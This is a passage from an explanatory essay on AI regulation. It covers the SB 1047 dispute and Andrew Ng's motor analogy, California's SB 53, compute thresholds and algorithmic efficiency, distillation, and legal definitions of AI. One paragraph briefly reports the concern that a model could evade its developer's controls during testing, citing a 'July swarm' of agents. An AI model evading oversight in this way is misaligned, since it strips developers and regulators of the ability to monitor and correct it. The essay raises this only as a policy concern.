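The third approach is the most disputed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models liable for some of the harm those models caused. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded several AI companies and manages an AI investment fund, attacked it in an article for TIME. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb, so Ng thought it made more sense "to regulate a blender, rather than its motor". He wanted rules on harmful applications, such as fake product reviews and non-consensual pornography. In an earlier statement to the US Senate, Ng argued that people can say what they want from an application, such as a safe medical device or a self-driving car that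 doesn't crash, and regulate it to match.

Andreessen's firm also opposed the bill, while the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, according to Fortune (2024). A page by its supporters, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, answered that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million and would require little or nothing new from nearly all application developers.

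Ng is right about most everyday harms. If an AI system gives someone an unfair credit score, a rule for lenders will help more than a rule about model size. He also has a good point about liability, because a developer often can't know what its customers will do.

But the motor is a poor comparison in two ways. Doctorow's objection to motor analogies applies here too, since the model behind an oven can still write software or plan a burglary if somebody accesses it another way. Also, a user can give a model a new application by typing a sentence, whereas turning a motor into a bomb takes an engineer, a workshop and explosives. A law on applications therefore has fewer people and companies to regulate for models than for motors.

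Supporters of rules on models also argue that some dangers arise before anyone chooses an application. Thieves could steal a model before its release, or it could evade its developer's controls during testing. The July swarm is an example, because no customer was using those agents. California's law requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Ng could reply that ordinary computer-crime and negligence laws cover a break-in, no matter whose software carries it out. Those laws provide a remedy afterwards, but they don't require a company to tell anyone what it found in its own tests.

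Governments sometimes restrict a product because of what it could be used for, rather than waiting to see how each buyer uses it. The EU, for example, restricts sales of ammonium nitrate to the public because this useful fertiliser can also go into bombs. So "regulate applications, not technology" has exceptions when the worst use is bad enough. Whether frontier AI models should be another exception depends on the probability of catastrophe, which is disputed.

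Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also targets the largest models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", because it relies on transparency. SB 53 doesn't make developers pay for whatever customers do with a model, so Ng's argument about liability applies much less to it.

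### Why lawmakers count operations

Newsom's objection is about measurement. Legislators want to regulate capability, but the laws count the operations used in training. More training generally makes a better model, but not always. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was clearly more capable.

Better methods also lower the amount of computing that a given capability requires. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that for language models this amount had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If the trend continues, a capability that takes $C_0$ operations today will take

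$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

operations after $t$ months. A capability that now requires $10^{26}$ operations would need only a tenth as many after about 27 months. A fixed threshold would then miss new models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. New York's original law covered some models made this way if they had "similar or equivalent capabilities" and cost more than $5 million in computing, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The final version dropped that clause, which came closest to regulating capability directly. The thresholds also don't count anything that happens after training, such as how long a model reasons before it answers or how many copies work together.

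The revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales wouldn't count as a large developer.

Legislators still have good reasons to count operations. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, so it knows in advance which rules will apply. Outsiders can check it roughly from the size of a data centre and the time it ran. Capability can be tested only once a model exists, and the results depend on who chooses the questions. California's legislators acknowledged the weakness of counting operations. Their findings warn that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and their statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported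 on a proposal that would require independent audits and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, rather than just measure them.

### Whether a thermostat is AI

All these laws also have to define AI. In California and New York, an AI model is a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence physical or virtual environments. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and its autonomy may vary. A thermostat meets every part of this definition except possibly inference, so the definition excludes it only if switching on the heating below 20 degrees doesn't count as inferring. McCarthy and Searle disagreed about much the same question.

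The loose wording causes little trouble in those two states because the duties apply only to general-purpose models above the computing threshold, which no thermostat comes close to reaching. The EU's definition is similar, but the AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. That exempts the thermostat, but probably not a toaster with a camera and a small program trained on photographs of toast. Such a toaster would legally be an AI system, but almost no duties would apply to it unless the program also performed a safety function in a product that needed outside approval.

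A broad definition of AI does little harm in a law that adds a second test, but it would cause trouble in a law that taxed or licensed everything called AI. California's first yearly review, due by 1 January 2027, must cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but need not cover the definition of AI.
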